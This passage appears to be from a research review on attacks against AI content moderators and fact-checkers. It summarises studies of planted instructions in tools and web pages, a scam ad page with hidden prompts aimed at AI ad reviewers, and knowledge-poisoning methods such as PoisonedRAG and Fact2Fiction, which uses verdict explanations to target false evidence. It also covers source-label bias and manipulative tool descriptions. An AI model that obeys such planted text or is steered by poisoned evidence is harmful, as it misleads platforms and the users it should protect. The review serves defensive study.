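Instructions written in invisible characters failed in all 209 valid trials, while instructions in Chinese or German that posed as compliance requirements succeeded 66.0% of the time. That result doesn't separate the effect of the language from that of the official tone, but it gives platforms that moderate in many languages a reason to test their defences in each one.

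#### What carries over to moderation

Shaikh and Montaruli measured data theft, not changed verdicts. Developers train models to protect secrets, so a request to send a private key to a stranger is relatively easy to recognise as an attack. Approving posts is routine for a moderator model, so an instruction to approve one might succeed more often. But an attacker has fewer options against a moderation system that gives its model few tools and accepts only a fixed set of answers. The 22.9% figure can't be adjusted for these differences, so it should not serve as an estimate for moderation.

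The scenarios also came from published techniques and were the same for every model. The researchers acknowledge that a low rate may be partly due to a model's exposure to similar attacks during training. A new attack could succeed more often.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible to tool poisoning, because it exploits their skill at following instructions. If this were generally true, a platform would have to choose between a moderation model that interprets its policy well and one that resists manipulation.

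The evidence in *MCPTox* was mixed and came mainly from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a reasoning step. Reasoning raised the attack success rate at every model size, for example from 14.0% to 41.8% in the smallest model. Size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

The 2026 results contradict the claim as a general rule. The three newest Anthropic models tested had rates below 2%, while the two older ones had rates above 12%. Mistral's models fit the claim better, since Large 3 was more vulnerable than both the smaller Ministral 3 and the older Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a developer's investment in safety training predicts resistance better than a model's size or age. They didn't measure that investment, but differences in training would explain why Anthropic's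 newer models were less vulnerable than its older ones, while Mistral's Large 3 was more vulnerable than Large 2.

Low attack success rates can also be misleading. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in *MCPTox* and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's later study, which used different attacks, tools and definitions of success. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't check how well each model completed its tasks without an attack, so the low rate could mean that R1 resisted the planted instructions or that it was bad at using the tools. A platform can find out which by running the same cases with and without the planted text.

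### Attacks on models that are moderating

A few experiments measure attacks during moderation, but they place the attack text in or beside the content under review instead of in a tool. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for posts that break several rules at once, includes such a test of one model, DeepSeek-v3.1, scored by macro F1, which gives each category of violation equal weight. A simple contradictory instruction lowered the score only from 0.57 to 0.56. Telling the model to play a character without restrictions lowered it to 0.42.

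The role-play attack made the moderator less reliable on both harmful and safe posts. The average share of a post's violations that the model identified fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of safe posts that it cleared fell from 97% to 72%.

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tests text written to look like a human annotator's objection to the model's verdict. On one hate speech dataset, the simplest version lowered Claude-4.5's accuracy from 85.6% to 41.8%. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 52.8% on hateful posts and from 88.7% to 30.8% on harmless posts. On a second dataset, overall accuracy fell from 74.8% to about 22%.

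This attack is a borderline case of prompt injection, since the text disputes a verdict instead of openly giving an order. It also requires a way to reply to the moderator, which the author of a post doesn't usually have, though a system that adds appeals or reviewers' comments to the context could provide one.

In that test, harmless posts were affected more than hateful ones. Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency when they reversed the labels in their case library. These results suggest that attackers may find it easier to get someone else's harmless post removed than to get a harmful post approved, which is the threat platforms naturally worry about.

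*GMP* also gives a rough measure of how much web access helps a moderator. With web search, KIMI-k2's F1 score across all labels rose from 0.72 to 0.75. This small gain has to be weighed against the new route that search opens for planted instructions, but the benchmark contains few posts that depend on recent events. Search would help much more with a claim about a town's water.

### A scam page addressed to an AI ad reviewer

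In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported evidence that someone had tried to deceive an AI moderator outside the laboratory. A web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. In some, the attacker claimed that a compliance team had already validated it. The attacker probably included so many in the hope that at least one would get past any screening the reviewer used.

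In a heading in its later article, published in March 2026, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review. Unit 42 confirmed the attempt, but it writes below the heading that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has succeeded against a deployed ad-checking system. Many retellings leave out this caveat. For instance, AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* describes the case under the heading "The First Confirmed Case".

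The article also gives two figures for the share of detected injections that aimed to bypass content moderation, 9.5% in its text and 5.5% in its chart. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because the text ranks this aim third and the chart shows two other aims at 8.1%. Using 9.5% also brings the chart's total to nearly 100%. Both figures describe what Unit 42's own monitoring detected, and the article doesn't give the number of pages they are based on.

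### How common planted instructions are on the web

Google looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had Google's Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, messages meant to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The attacks were mostly unsophisticated. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from a very small base.

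Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security company Forcepoint, describes ten planted instructions found on live websites. It lists systems that review pages for advertising or moderation among those at risk, but doesn't measure whether any of the instructions worked. Two of the instructions try to make an AI system refuse to process the page. In moderation, a refusal would have the same effect as an approval if the platform leaves a post up whenever its model fails to answer.

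*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts that Google's post lacks. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Many were defensive, such as those meant to protect personal information or identify bots. The most common aim was to make AI systems produce useless output. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed instructions with unusual wording.

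Researchers ran 5,200 trials to test whether 13 models would obey instructions already planted in web pages they were summarising. Smaller models obeyed in at most 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are well below those in the tool-poisoning studies, where researchers designed the attacks to work. The instructions found on the web were crude, and a determined attacker could do better.

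Most of the instructions came from the websites' own operators. Only 220 of the 12,075 (1.8%) came from comments and other user contributions, the kind of text that a social platform moderates. However, Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where Google's researchers have also seen planted instructions. They are reserving those for a separate study.

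## False evidence planted in sources

In knowledge poisoning, an attacker plants false or misleading statements in a source so that a model retrieves them and treats them as true. The attacker doesn't need to give the model any instructions. In the water-supply example, the attacker might publish a page that looks like a local news report and describes bacteria in that morning's samples. Even a model that follows the platform's instructions perfectly could find this page while searching for evidence, treat it as true and allow the false warning.

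Defences against planted instructions don't stop false evidence. A platform can tell its model never to obey commands in retrieved text, and developers can train the model to follow that rule. But the platform retrieves the text so that the model can rely on what it states. A well-made false report could deceive a careful human moderator too.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes what a planted passage must do to make an AI system give a false answer. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds passages to the collection that the system searches. The attacker can't read the rest of the collection or use the model.

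The retrieval condition requires the search to return the planted passage. The system compares the question's embedding with that of every passage in the collection and gives the model only the closest matches, five in most of these experiments, so a planted passage that ranks lower has no effect.

The generation condition requires the passage to lead the model to the attacker's false answer. Zou and colleagues check this by giving the model the planted passage alone. If the model then gives the false answer, it is more likely to give it when it reads the passage alongside others.

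To work, a planted passage must be returned by the search and be able to produce the false answer, and it can easily meet only one of these conditions. The researchers tested this on 100 general-knowledge questions, adding five passages per question to a collection of about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. Passages that only matched the question's wording always reached the model but produced the false answer 3% of the time. When the passages were plain false statements, the search returned 48% of them and the attack succeeded for 69% of the questions. Passages designed to meet both conditions succeeded for 97% of the questions.

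Success rates on two other question sets were 99% and 91%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from PaLM 2, which Google has long since replaced, and from a test of answering questions, not moderating posts. The two conditions still apply to any system that retrieves and reads text.

The attack was less effective against an AI agent that searched in several steps, as modern fact-checking systems do. It succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the same three sets.

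### Fact-checkers that split a claim into questions

Of the systems that have been tested, automated fact-checkers are the most similar to an AI moderator that consults the web. In *FACT2FICTION*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked two of them, InFact and DEFAME. Both are agentic, meaning that AI agents plan and carry out the searches.

InFact turns a claim into a list of sub-questions, searches for evidence on each and combines the answers into a verdict. DEFAME instead plans a search, reads the results and adjusts its next search over several rounds. Both systems label a claim as supported or refuted, or label the evidence as insufficient or conflicting.

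He and colleagues illustrate the benefit of tracing a story's origin with a claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker using the PoisonedRAG method would plant passages saying that the letter exists. A fact-checker that also checks who first published the story finds Scoopertino, a satirical website, and can reject the claim despite the planted passages.

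The attacker therefore has to plant false evidence on every point the fact-checker might check, and all of it has to be consistent. For the water post, a fact-checker might ask whether the utility has reported a problem, whether the health authority has issued a notice and where the photograph came from. A single fake news report about bacteria would leave most of these questions unanswered.

Fact2Fiction, the researchers' attack, automates this work. One AI agent predicts up to ten sub-questions and plans a consistent set of false answers, and another writes the passages. The attacker also submits the claim to the fact-checker beforehand and reads the explanation of its verdict to learn which evidence mattered most. The attacker can then direct more of the planted passages at that evidence.

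This use of explanations is a problem for moderation because platforms explain their decisions so that users can understand and appeal them. With few planted passages, directing them at the most important points raised the attack's success rate against InFact from 33.6% to 46.0%. With eight times as many passages, the gain was only 3 percentage points. Explanations seem to help attackers most when they can't plant enough passages to cover every point.

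### How often Fact2Fiction succeeded

The researchers used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim comes with a set of evidence from Google Search, averaging 823 items. For each of the two fact-checking systems, DEFAME and InFact, they attacked only claims that the system had judged correctly, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. The poisoning budget is the number of planted passages as a percentage of the genuine ones. An attack counted as successful only if it reversed the verdict, from supported to refuted or the other way round.

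| Budget | DEFAME: PoisonedRAG | DEFAME: Fact2Fiction | InFact: PoisonedRAG | InFact: Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 8 passages) | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| 2% (about 16) | 40.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% | 54.5% |
| 4% (about 33) | 45.0% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| 8% (about 66) | 42.4% | 63.6% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

He and colleagues describe Fact2Fiction's advantage as 8.9% to 21.2%. These are percentage-point differences, and both come from DEFAME. The largest gap, from 42.4% to 63.6%, is a relative increase of 50%.

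PoisonedRAG gained little from planting more passages, probably because the extra ones repeated the same point. Fact2Fiction kept improving because it could spread the extra passages over more sub-questions.

Planted passages can be a small share of the collection but a large share of what the model reads. At the 1% budget, Fact2Fiction's passages made up 65% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved. They made up only 25% of the evidence that InFact retrieved, yet the attack succeeded slightly more often against InFact. An attacker may not need to supply most of the evidence if the planted passages answer the right sub-questions.

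The researchers also planted passages with a direct instruction to the fact-checker to return a certain verdict. At the 1% budget, these succeeded 19.3% of the time against DEFAME and 16.1% against InFact, less than half as often as Fact2Fiction. This shows that a system can resist a simple injection and still be easy to mislead with false evidence. Because the instructions were crude, it doesn't show that false evidence always works better than planted instructions.

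An attacker may not need to reverse the verdict either. At the same budget, DEFAME gave a wrong answer for 55.8% of the claims, including cases where it found the evidence insufficient. A finding of insufficient evidence would be enough to protect a false post on a platform that leaves posts up by default. The comparison has no repeat run without planted evidence, so ordinary variation in the models' answers may account for some of the errors.

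Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. At the 1% budget, Fact2Fiction's success rate against DEFAME was 42.4% with GPT-4o-mini, but about 25% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. All three models are now out of date.

He and colleagues also put their passages straight into the evidence collections. A real attacker would first have to publish pages and get a search engine to return them.

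### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected poisoning on the open web is the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as 150 sites that collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and produce no original content.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots in March 2025. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time. They counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and concluded that it was deliberately publishing for AI systems instead of human readers. They cited a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based there,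 who said that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

The audit covered 15 false stories, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The chatbots debunked them in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%. Alongside the audit, NewsGuard launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

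Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported very different results in the Harvard Kennedy School (HKS) Misinformation Review. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers attributed the citations mainly to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have barely covered, so a search returns whatever exists.

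#### Why the two results differ

The studies asked different kinds of questions. Alyukov and colleagues asked 13 neutral yes-or-no questions and published them all. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three covered widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. NewsGuard did not release its full set. In an Al Jazeera opinion article, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, Alyukov wrote that two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to provoke falsehoods or present them as facts.

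Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if it confirmed the false claim. According to Alyukov, NewsGuard also counted answers that urged caution because a claim was unverified. The 33% and 5% figures therefore measure different things, and neither is an estimate of how often an ordinary user would encounter Russian propaganda.

The HKS study's 416 answers came from asking the same 13 questions 32 times each, across chatbots, cities and repeated sessions. This repetition shows how consistent the chatbots are, but little about how they would answer other questions.

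Its evidence on the cause is also weaker than its title suggests. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure ones, not to the three general questions. Alyukov and colleagues take this as support for data voids over deliberate seeding. But seeding would also work best on obscure topics, where planted pages have little competition, so the pattern fits both explanations. The researchers accept that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at such gaps, but they consider it unlikely because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

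The two explanations are compatible. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how disinformation exploits data voids once fringe outlets have repeated a story widely enough. A data void makes Zou and colleagues' retrieval condition easy to meet, whether the publisher wanted to influence an AI system or just wanted readers.

Stronger evidence of intent has since emerged about a different organisation, Russia's Social Design Agency, which is under US, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the agency. The documents describe plans for websites that would influence search engines and chatbots, including imitations of Wikipedia and about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three of the imitation encyclopedias existed before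 a hosting company blocked them. The documents show what the agency wanted to do, but they don't show whether it changed any chatbot's answers.

#### Later audits

Researchers have since run larger and more varied tests. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos examined claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions based on known data voids. For the largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro automatically generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

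| Audit | Questions about | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories from the Pravda network | 15 stories, 10 chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Well-known and obscure Kremlin claims | 13 questions, 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 5 models, 3,000 answers | About 17% supported the claim; 52% refuted it |
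| GDI | Contested or false claims in known data voids | 2 models, 128 answers each | About 70% repeated the claim; roughly 20% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 34% (Mistral Large) presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news | 6,000 questions, 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives, even on questions about those narratives |

NewsGuard's later results were more reassuring than its first audit. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a joint test by NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR. Chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

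Greene and Shapiro's audit gives the best estimate of how often, in general, chatbots spread Kremlin narratives about Ukraine. In the underlying study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, they criticise earlier researchers for using few questions and not explaining how they chose them. Their results make it hard to argue that propaganda has broadly corrupted the leading chatbots.

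A moderator model faces a different mix of questions, though, because its questions come from the posts it reviews. Someone who wants a false post to stay up can choose an event that no reliable outlet has covered, publish pages about it and then write the post. GDI's test is closest to that situation, and its rates are much more worrying. None of these audits tested a moderation system.

GDI also found that repeating a question could produce very different answers. It asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Some answers presented the capture as fact, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, with or without a warning, and others reported no evidence for it. A moderation system with the same inconsistency could remove one copy of a post and allow another.

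Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough to correct the answers. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change, although 34 answers are too few to rule out an effect.

### The water supply with five passages

Suppose the town's water is safe and the moderator's search returns five passages. Every genuine passage says the water is safe, and every planted one says it is contaminated. The platform gives each passage one vote and removes the post if most say the water is safe.

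The last column below shows how often Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded when they fixed the number of planted passages among the five given to the model. The figures come from the general-knowledge questions described earlier, with no restriction on how the model weighed the passages.

| Planted passages | Votes for "safe" and "contaminated" | Verdict under the majority rule | Attack success without the rule, in Zou and colleagues |
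|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 0 | Remove (correct) | Not applicable |
| 1 | 4 and 1 | Remove (correct) | 48% |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | Remove (correct) | 76% |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | Allow (wrong) | 84% |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | Allow (wrong) | 90% |
| 5 | 0 and 5 | Allow (wrong) | 100% |

Under the majority rule, the first two planted passages don't change the verdict, and the third reverses it. A model reading the passages has no such threshold, and a single planted passage was enough in nearly half of Zou and colleagues' trials.

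That result appears to conflict with *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which states that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when planted passages outnumber those containing the correct answer. The two are at least partly compatible, because a genuine passage may be on topic without answering the question. One planted passage can therefore outnumber the passages with the correct answer even when the other four are genuine.

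The same thing could happen in the water example, which assumes that every genuine passage either supports or contradicts the post. If two of them were about water prices, they would not count as votes for either side. Two planted passages would then outnumber the one remaining genuine passage, and the system would allow the post.

The example also gives all passages equal weight and treats them as independent. A notice from the water utility should count for more than an anonymous blog, and five pages from one attacker should not count as five independent sources. Corroboration rules try to account for this by testing whether sources are independent.

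The table also does not show how likely each row is. In the Fact2Fiction experiment, planted passages made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved at the smallest budget in the table. In a set of five, that is slightly more than three passages, enough to win the vote. A small town with little news coverage would probably be an easier target than a capital city.

Three planted passages could also get a true warning removed. A platform could send every three-to-two split to a human reviewer, who would see the cases with two or three planted passages. With four or five, the vote would look decisive and the system would act without human review.

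## Context that is biased without being false

An AI moderator can read only true statements and still reach the wrong verdict. In the water-supply example, suppose the search returns three accurate reports of past contamination in the town but omits the utility's notice from that morning. The false warning then looks plausible, and the model may allow it.

Context is biased if it skews a verdict and poisoned if someone deliberately uses it to try to change one, so the same context can be both. A planted instruction that doesn't affect any model's verdict is poisoned but not biased.

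Defining poisoning by intent alone would be too broad, because a user who sends a one-sided appeal also tries to influence the verdict. The user does so openly, however, so the platform can weigh the appeal accordingly. A poisoner hides the change to the context, its purpose or who made it.

### Four hard cases

| Case | How it pushes verdicts | When it is also poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| A dossier of true but selective facts about a person | It leaves out facts that point the other way | Its compiler disguises it as neutral reference material for moderators to find |
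| A search ranking shaped by paid optimisation | The model reads the pages whose owners paid and may never reach the others | The client secretly pays to influence moderation, beyond attracting customers |
| A mass-reporting campaign made up of sincere reports | The platform mistakes one organised reaction for many separate ones | The organiser hides the coordination to get the post removed |
| A fact-check archive that barely covers one language | False claims in that language go unchallenged and true ones unconfirmed | Only if someone has deliberately removed or blocked entries |

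In the reporting campaign, every participant may honestly believe that the post breaks the rules. A platform that checked the reports one by one would find nothing wrong, because the organiser has manipulated only the number of reports. With paid optimisation, the search results look the same whatever the client's motive, so the platform often can't tell whether it is dealing with poisoning.

Someone whose true warning disappears is harmed equally whether or not anyone biased the context deliberately, but the remedies differ. A platform can ban an organiser or block a poisoned source. If the archive is thin, nobody is to blame, and the platform has to find or pay for better coverage.

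Researchers have tested how author labels, other people's votes and earlier verdicts affect models doing moderation tasks. The evidence on ranking, repetition and passage order comes from fact-checking and question answering, and the evidence on tool wording comes from general AI agents.

### Selection and ranking

A search may match thousands of pages, but the model reads only a few, so the search operator's choices shape the evidence. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied political bias in the sources that language models cite and warned that a few outlets could disproportionately influence what people see through AI search. Publishers can also tailor pages so that AI systems retrieve and cite them, a practice called generative-engine optimisation. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes coordinated web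 publication as a way to manipulate the evidence these systems use.

Selecting different documents doesn't always change the verdict, though. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) used deliberately biased prompts to test a fact-checking system built on Meta's Llama 3.1. About half of the retrieved documents changed, but the verdicts shifted by only 0 to 4%. This may be because different pages often report the same facts. Llama could also reach a conclusion on about half of the claims from its training alone.

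Neither reason would apply much to same-day news from a small town, where leaving out one page could remove the only good evidence. Still, the result suggests that a platform shouldn't judge bias by the search results alone and needs to measure whether the verdicts change.

### Source labels

The same words can receive a different judgment when a model is told that someone else wrote them. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, measured this in two stages. (The journal Science Advances published the final version in November 2025.)

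1. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 sensitive topics, for a total of 4,800.
2. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions. The prompt named no author, a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

This produced 192,000 ratings. When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a rating model with a writing model. When the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China, agreement fell in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2%.

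The effect was much larger on politics and international relations. Agreement on these topics fell by 24.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2% for Grok 2 and 2.6% for o3-mini, compared with when no author was named. Mistral's fall of 4.5% was not statistically significant.

DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of a statement favouring universal public healthcare similarly dropped from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Both models may have judged whether the opinion suited the author's nationality instead of judging the opinion itself.

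A moderation system with this tendency could be especially unfair to dissidents, whose posts contradict their governments by definition. Germani and Spitale also warn about content moderation, but they measured agreement with opinions, not decisions about whether posts break rules. The models they tested are also out of date. The effect varied by topic, so a platform couldn't correct for it with one fixed adjustment. On the war in Gaza, for example, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person.

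Some direct evidence from hate speech detection shows that a label can be useful. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) told two models which country a post came from and compared their answers with those of annotators from that country. For FlanT5-XXL, an open Google model, agreement improved for all five countries tested. GPT-3.5 remained closer to annotators in the United States, Britain and Australia than to those in South Africa and Singapore. Both models are now old, but the improvement shows why a platform shouldn't delete every label.

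Labels on evidence matter as well as labels on posts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. In the water-supply example, this preference would help the utility's notice prevail over an anonymous post. It would also help a false notice prevail if the utility were hiding contamination and a resident had posted genuine test results.

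Sending such cases to people doesn't remove the problem. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues biased people's judgments of faulty arguments more than they biased language models' judgments.

### The order and volume of passages

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could overturn the models' preference for official sources. They put a government source against social media in three ways:

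- When two different social media accounts made the same claim in separate tables, the preference moved by an average of 34 points towards social media.
- When one account's table simply appeared twice, it moved by 30 points.
- When a single table named both accounts, it moved by only 6 points.

The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it. Ten websites that reprint one news agency story could have a similar effect without any intent to mislead. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect by up to 79%.

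The position of evidence within the context can also affect a model's accuracy. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models the correct evidence for a claim and surrounded it with irrelevant text. The models were generally more accurate when the evidence came at the beginning or end.

On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B judged 62% of claims correctly with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. When the evidence was halfway through about 16,000 tokens of text, accuracy fell to 52%, which was worse than with no evidence. Accuracy varied much less for the larger Qwen3-32B, so a platform should test the model it uses.

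A model's earlier verdicts can also become context if a platform judges many posts in one conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on content moderation, code review and nutrition. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier answers that were mostly yes or mostly no. The earlier answers changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five had as much effect as fifty.

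The result for moderation is weak, since its confidence interval just touches zero. Its direction is also uncertain, because Temkit describes the models as following their earlier answers, but the average bias score is negative, which the paper defines as moving away from them. A platform can avoid any effect of earlier answers by starting a fresh conversation for each post.

### User reports and shared lists

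A moderator who sees only a report count knows how many people objected to a post, but not whether they did so independently or how many people saw it. Twelve reports mean that a much larger share of viewers objected if 20 people saw the post than if two million did.

Even uncoordinated reports can be skewed. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) used mock online environments to test whether people's reports depend on how abusive a comment is or on which group it targets. As its title indicates, group loyalty affected reporting. Coordination adds to the skew. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people flag content, cites research on Chinese fan groups that report their rivals to restrain opposing voices. *There is literally zero funding* (2026), which examines the organisations that EU law recognises as trusted flaggers, notes that people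 can use reporting to silence marginalised groups.

Masud and colleagues also ran the closest test of how reports affect an AI moderator. They told the models that a certain percentage of people had labelled a post hateful, and these invented percentages influenced the models' labels. The researchers think genuine community judgments could guide the model, but attackers could also exploit this influence. They didn't simulate a reporting campaign, so the experiment doesn't show how many reports would reverse a verdict.

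The choice of reviewers matters even when they are all honest. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares a group of human reviewers matched to Reddit's users with one matched to the general population. When a majority of five reviewers decided, the Reddit-matched group scored 5.0 points lower on protecting women from perceived toxicity. For men, the difference was 0.8 points. When one flag out of five was enough for removal, the Reddit-matched group scored 10.7 points lower on protecting women and 3.7 points higher on protecting men.

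Platforms also share block lists of accounts or websites, and hash lists, which contain digital fingerprints of known harmful images and videos. A wrong entry could spread one organisation's mistake to every platform that uses the list. If an AI moderator saw matches from three services that had copied the same entry, it might treat them as three independent confirmations. This risk is inferred from how the lists work, not measured in AI moderators.

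### Missing coverage

Fact-checks exist only where someone has the time and money to write them. *Lost in translation* (2023) collected 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages and found that availability varied by region, depending on where fact-checking organisations operate. Fact-checkers also concentrate on widely shared claims, so a rumour about one town's water might never reach them. They often publish after a claim has spread.

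Community Notes is the system through which users of X add context to posts. *Community Notes* (2025) counts 185 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network, of which 59 publish mainly in English. Among non-English notes that cited an organisation in the network, 30.6% linked to at least one that publishes mainly in a different language from the note.

The gap differs greatly between languages. Among notes that cited the network, only 23.9% of those in Italian cited an Italian-language organisation, while 93.7% of those in Indonesian cited an Indonesian-language one. Language models can read foreign fact-checks, so a gap in one language matters much less for a global rumour than for a local event that no foreign organisation has covered.

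These studies measure what information is available to people, not how often gaps in it cause wrong AI verdicts. The gaps would bias moderation toward keeping false posts if the platform leaves unverified posts up by default, and toward removing true warnings if it takes them down. Publishers can also exploit these gaps deliberately, which was the central issue in the dispute over the Pravda network.

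### Wording that makes a model choose a tool

When several MCP servers offer similar tools, the model chooses between them largely by their descriptions. A provider can attract more calls by writing a more appealing description, without hiding any instruction in it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, classifies this as manipulating the selection process rather than corrupting inputs.

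*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested promotional descriptions on eight kinds of server, including web search. A promoted server competed with five others that did the same job, so by chance it would get 16.7% of the calls. With an openly boastful description, it got every call in almost all settings. With subtler advertising, its average share ranged from 22% with GPT-4o to 92% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the subtler descriptions, those written to sound like expert endorsements worked best. AI reviewers flagged none of the refined versions of these endorsements as suspicious, although they flagged 10% of the original, unpromoted descriptions.

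Promotional descriptions sometimes stopped working when most servers used them. When six servers had promotional descriptions and two had plain ones, three of the five models always chose a server with a plain description. That test covered only one kind of server, and the main experiment used only ten requests per kind.

Two follow-ups from 2026 separate the causes more carefully. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose between pairs of tools. Combining several kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When the descriptions were identical, the share for the tool listed first was about 72 points higher than for the other. A checkable fact about the tool's performance helped about as much as a single superlative.

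Praise also increased how often the smaller model chose a tool whose numerical limit was too low for the task, from 16% to 51%. But neither model ever chose a tool whose description ruled out the required region or language.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found that even the names of a tool's inputs affect whether a model chooses it. Five models chose between two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. Renaming the field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut a tool's share of the choices to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it "receiver" left that share between 35% and 51%. When only one tool could meet a requirement in the request, all five models chose that tool.

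The effect on moderation depends on how different the tools are. Suppose the platform offers two news searches, and only one includes the town's local newspaper. If the model chooses the other because of its description, it may never see the fact-check. None of these experiments followed a tool choice through to a moderation verdict. A platform can avoid the risk by having its own software call a fixed search tool, or both tools, for every factual claim.

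*Advertising to Agents* also compares remedies. A "Sponsored" label reduced the advantage of promotional text by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. A warning in the model's instructions had a clear effect on only one model. Listing capabilities in separate fields without sales text raised the smaller model's correct choices from 49% to 88% when numerical limits mattered.

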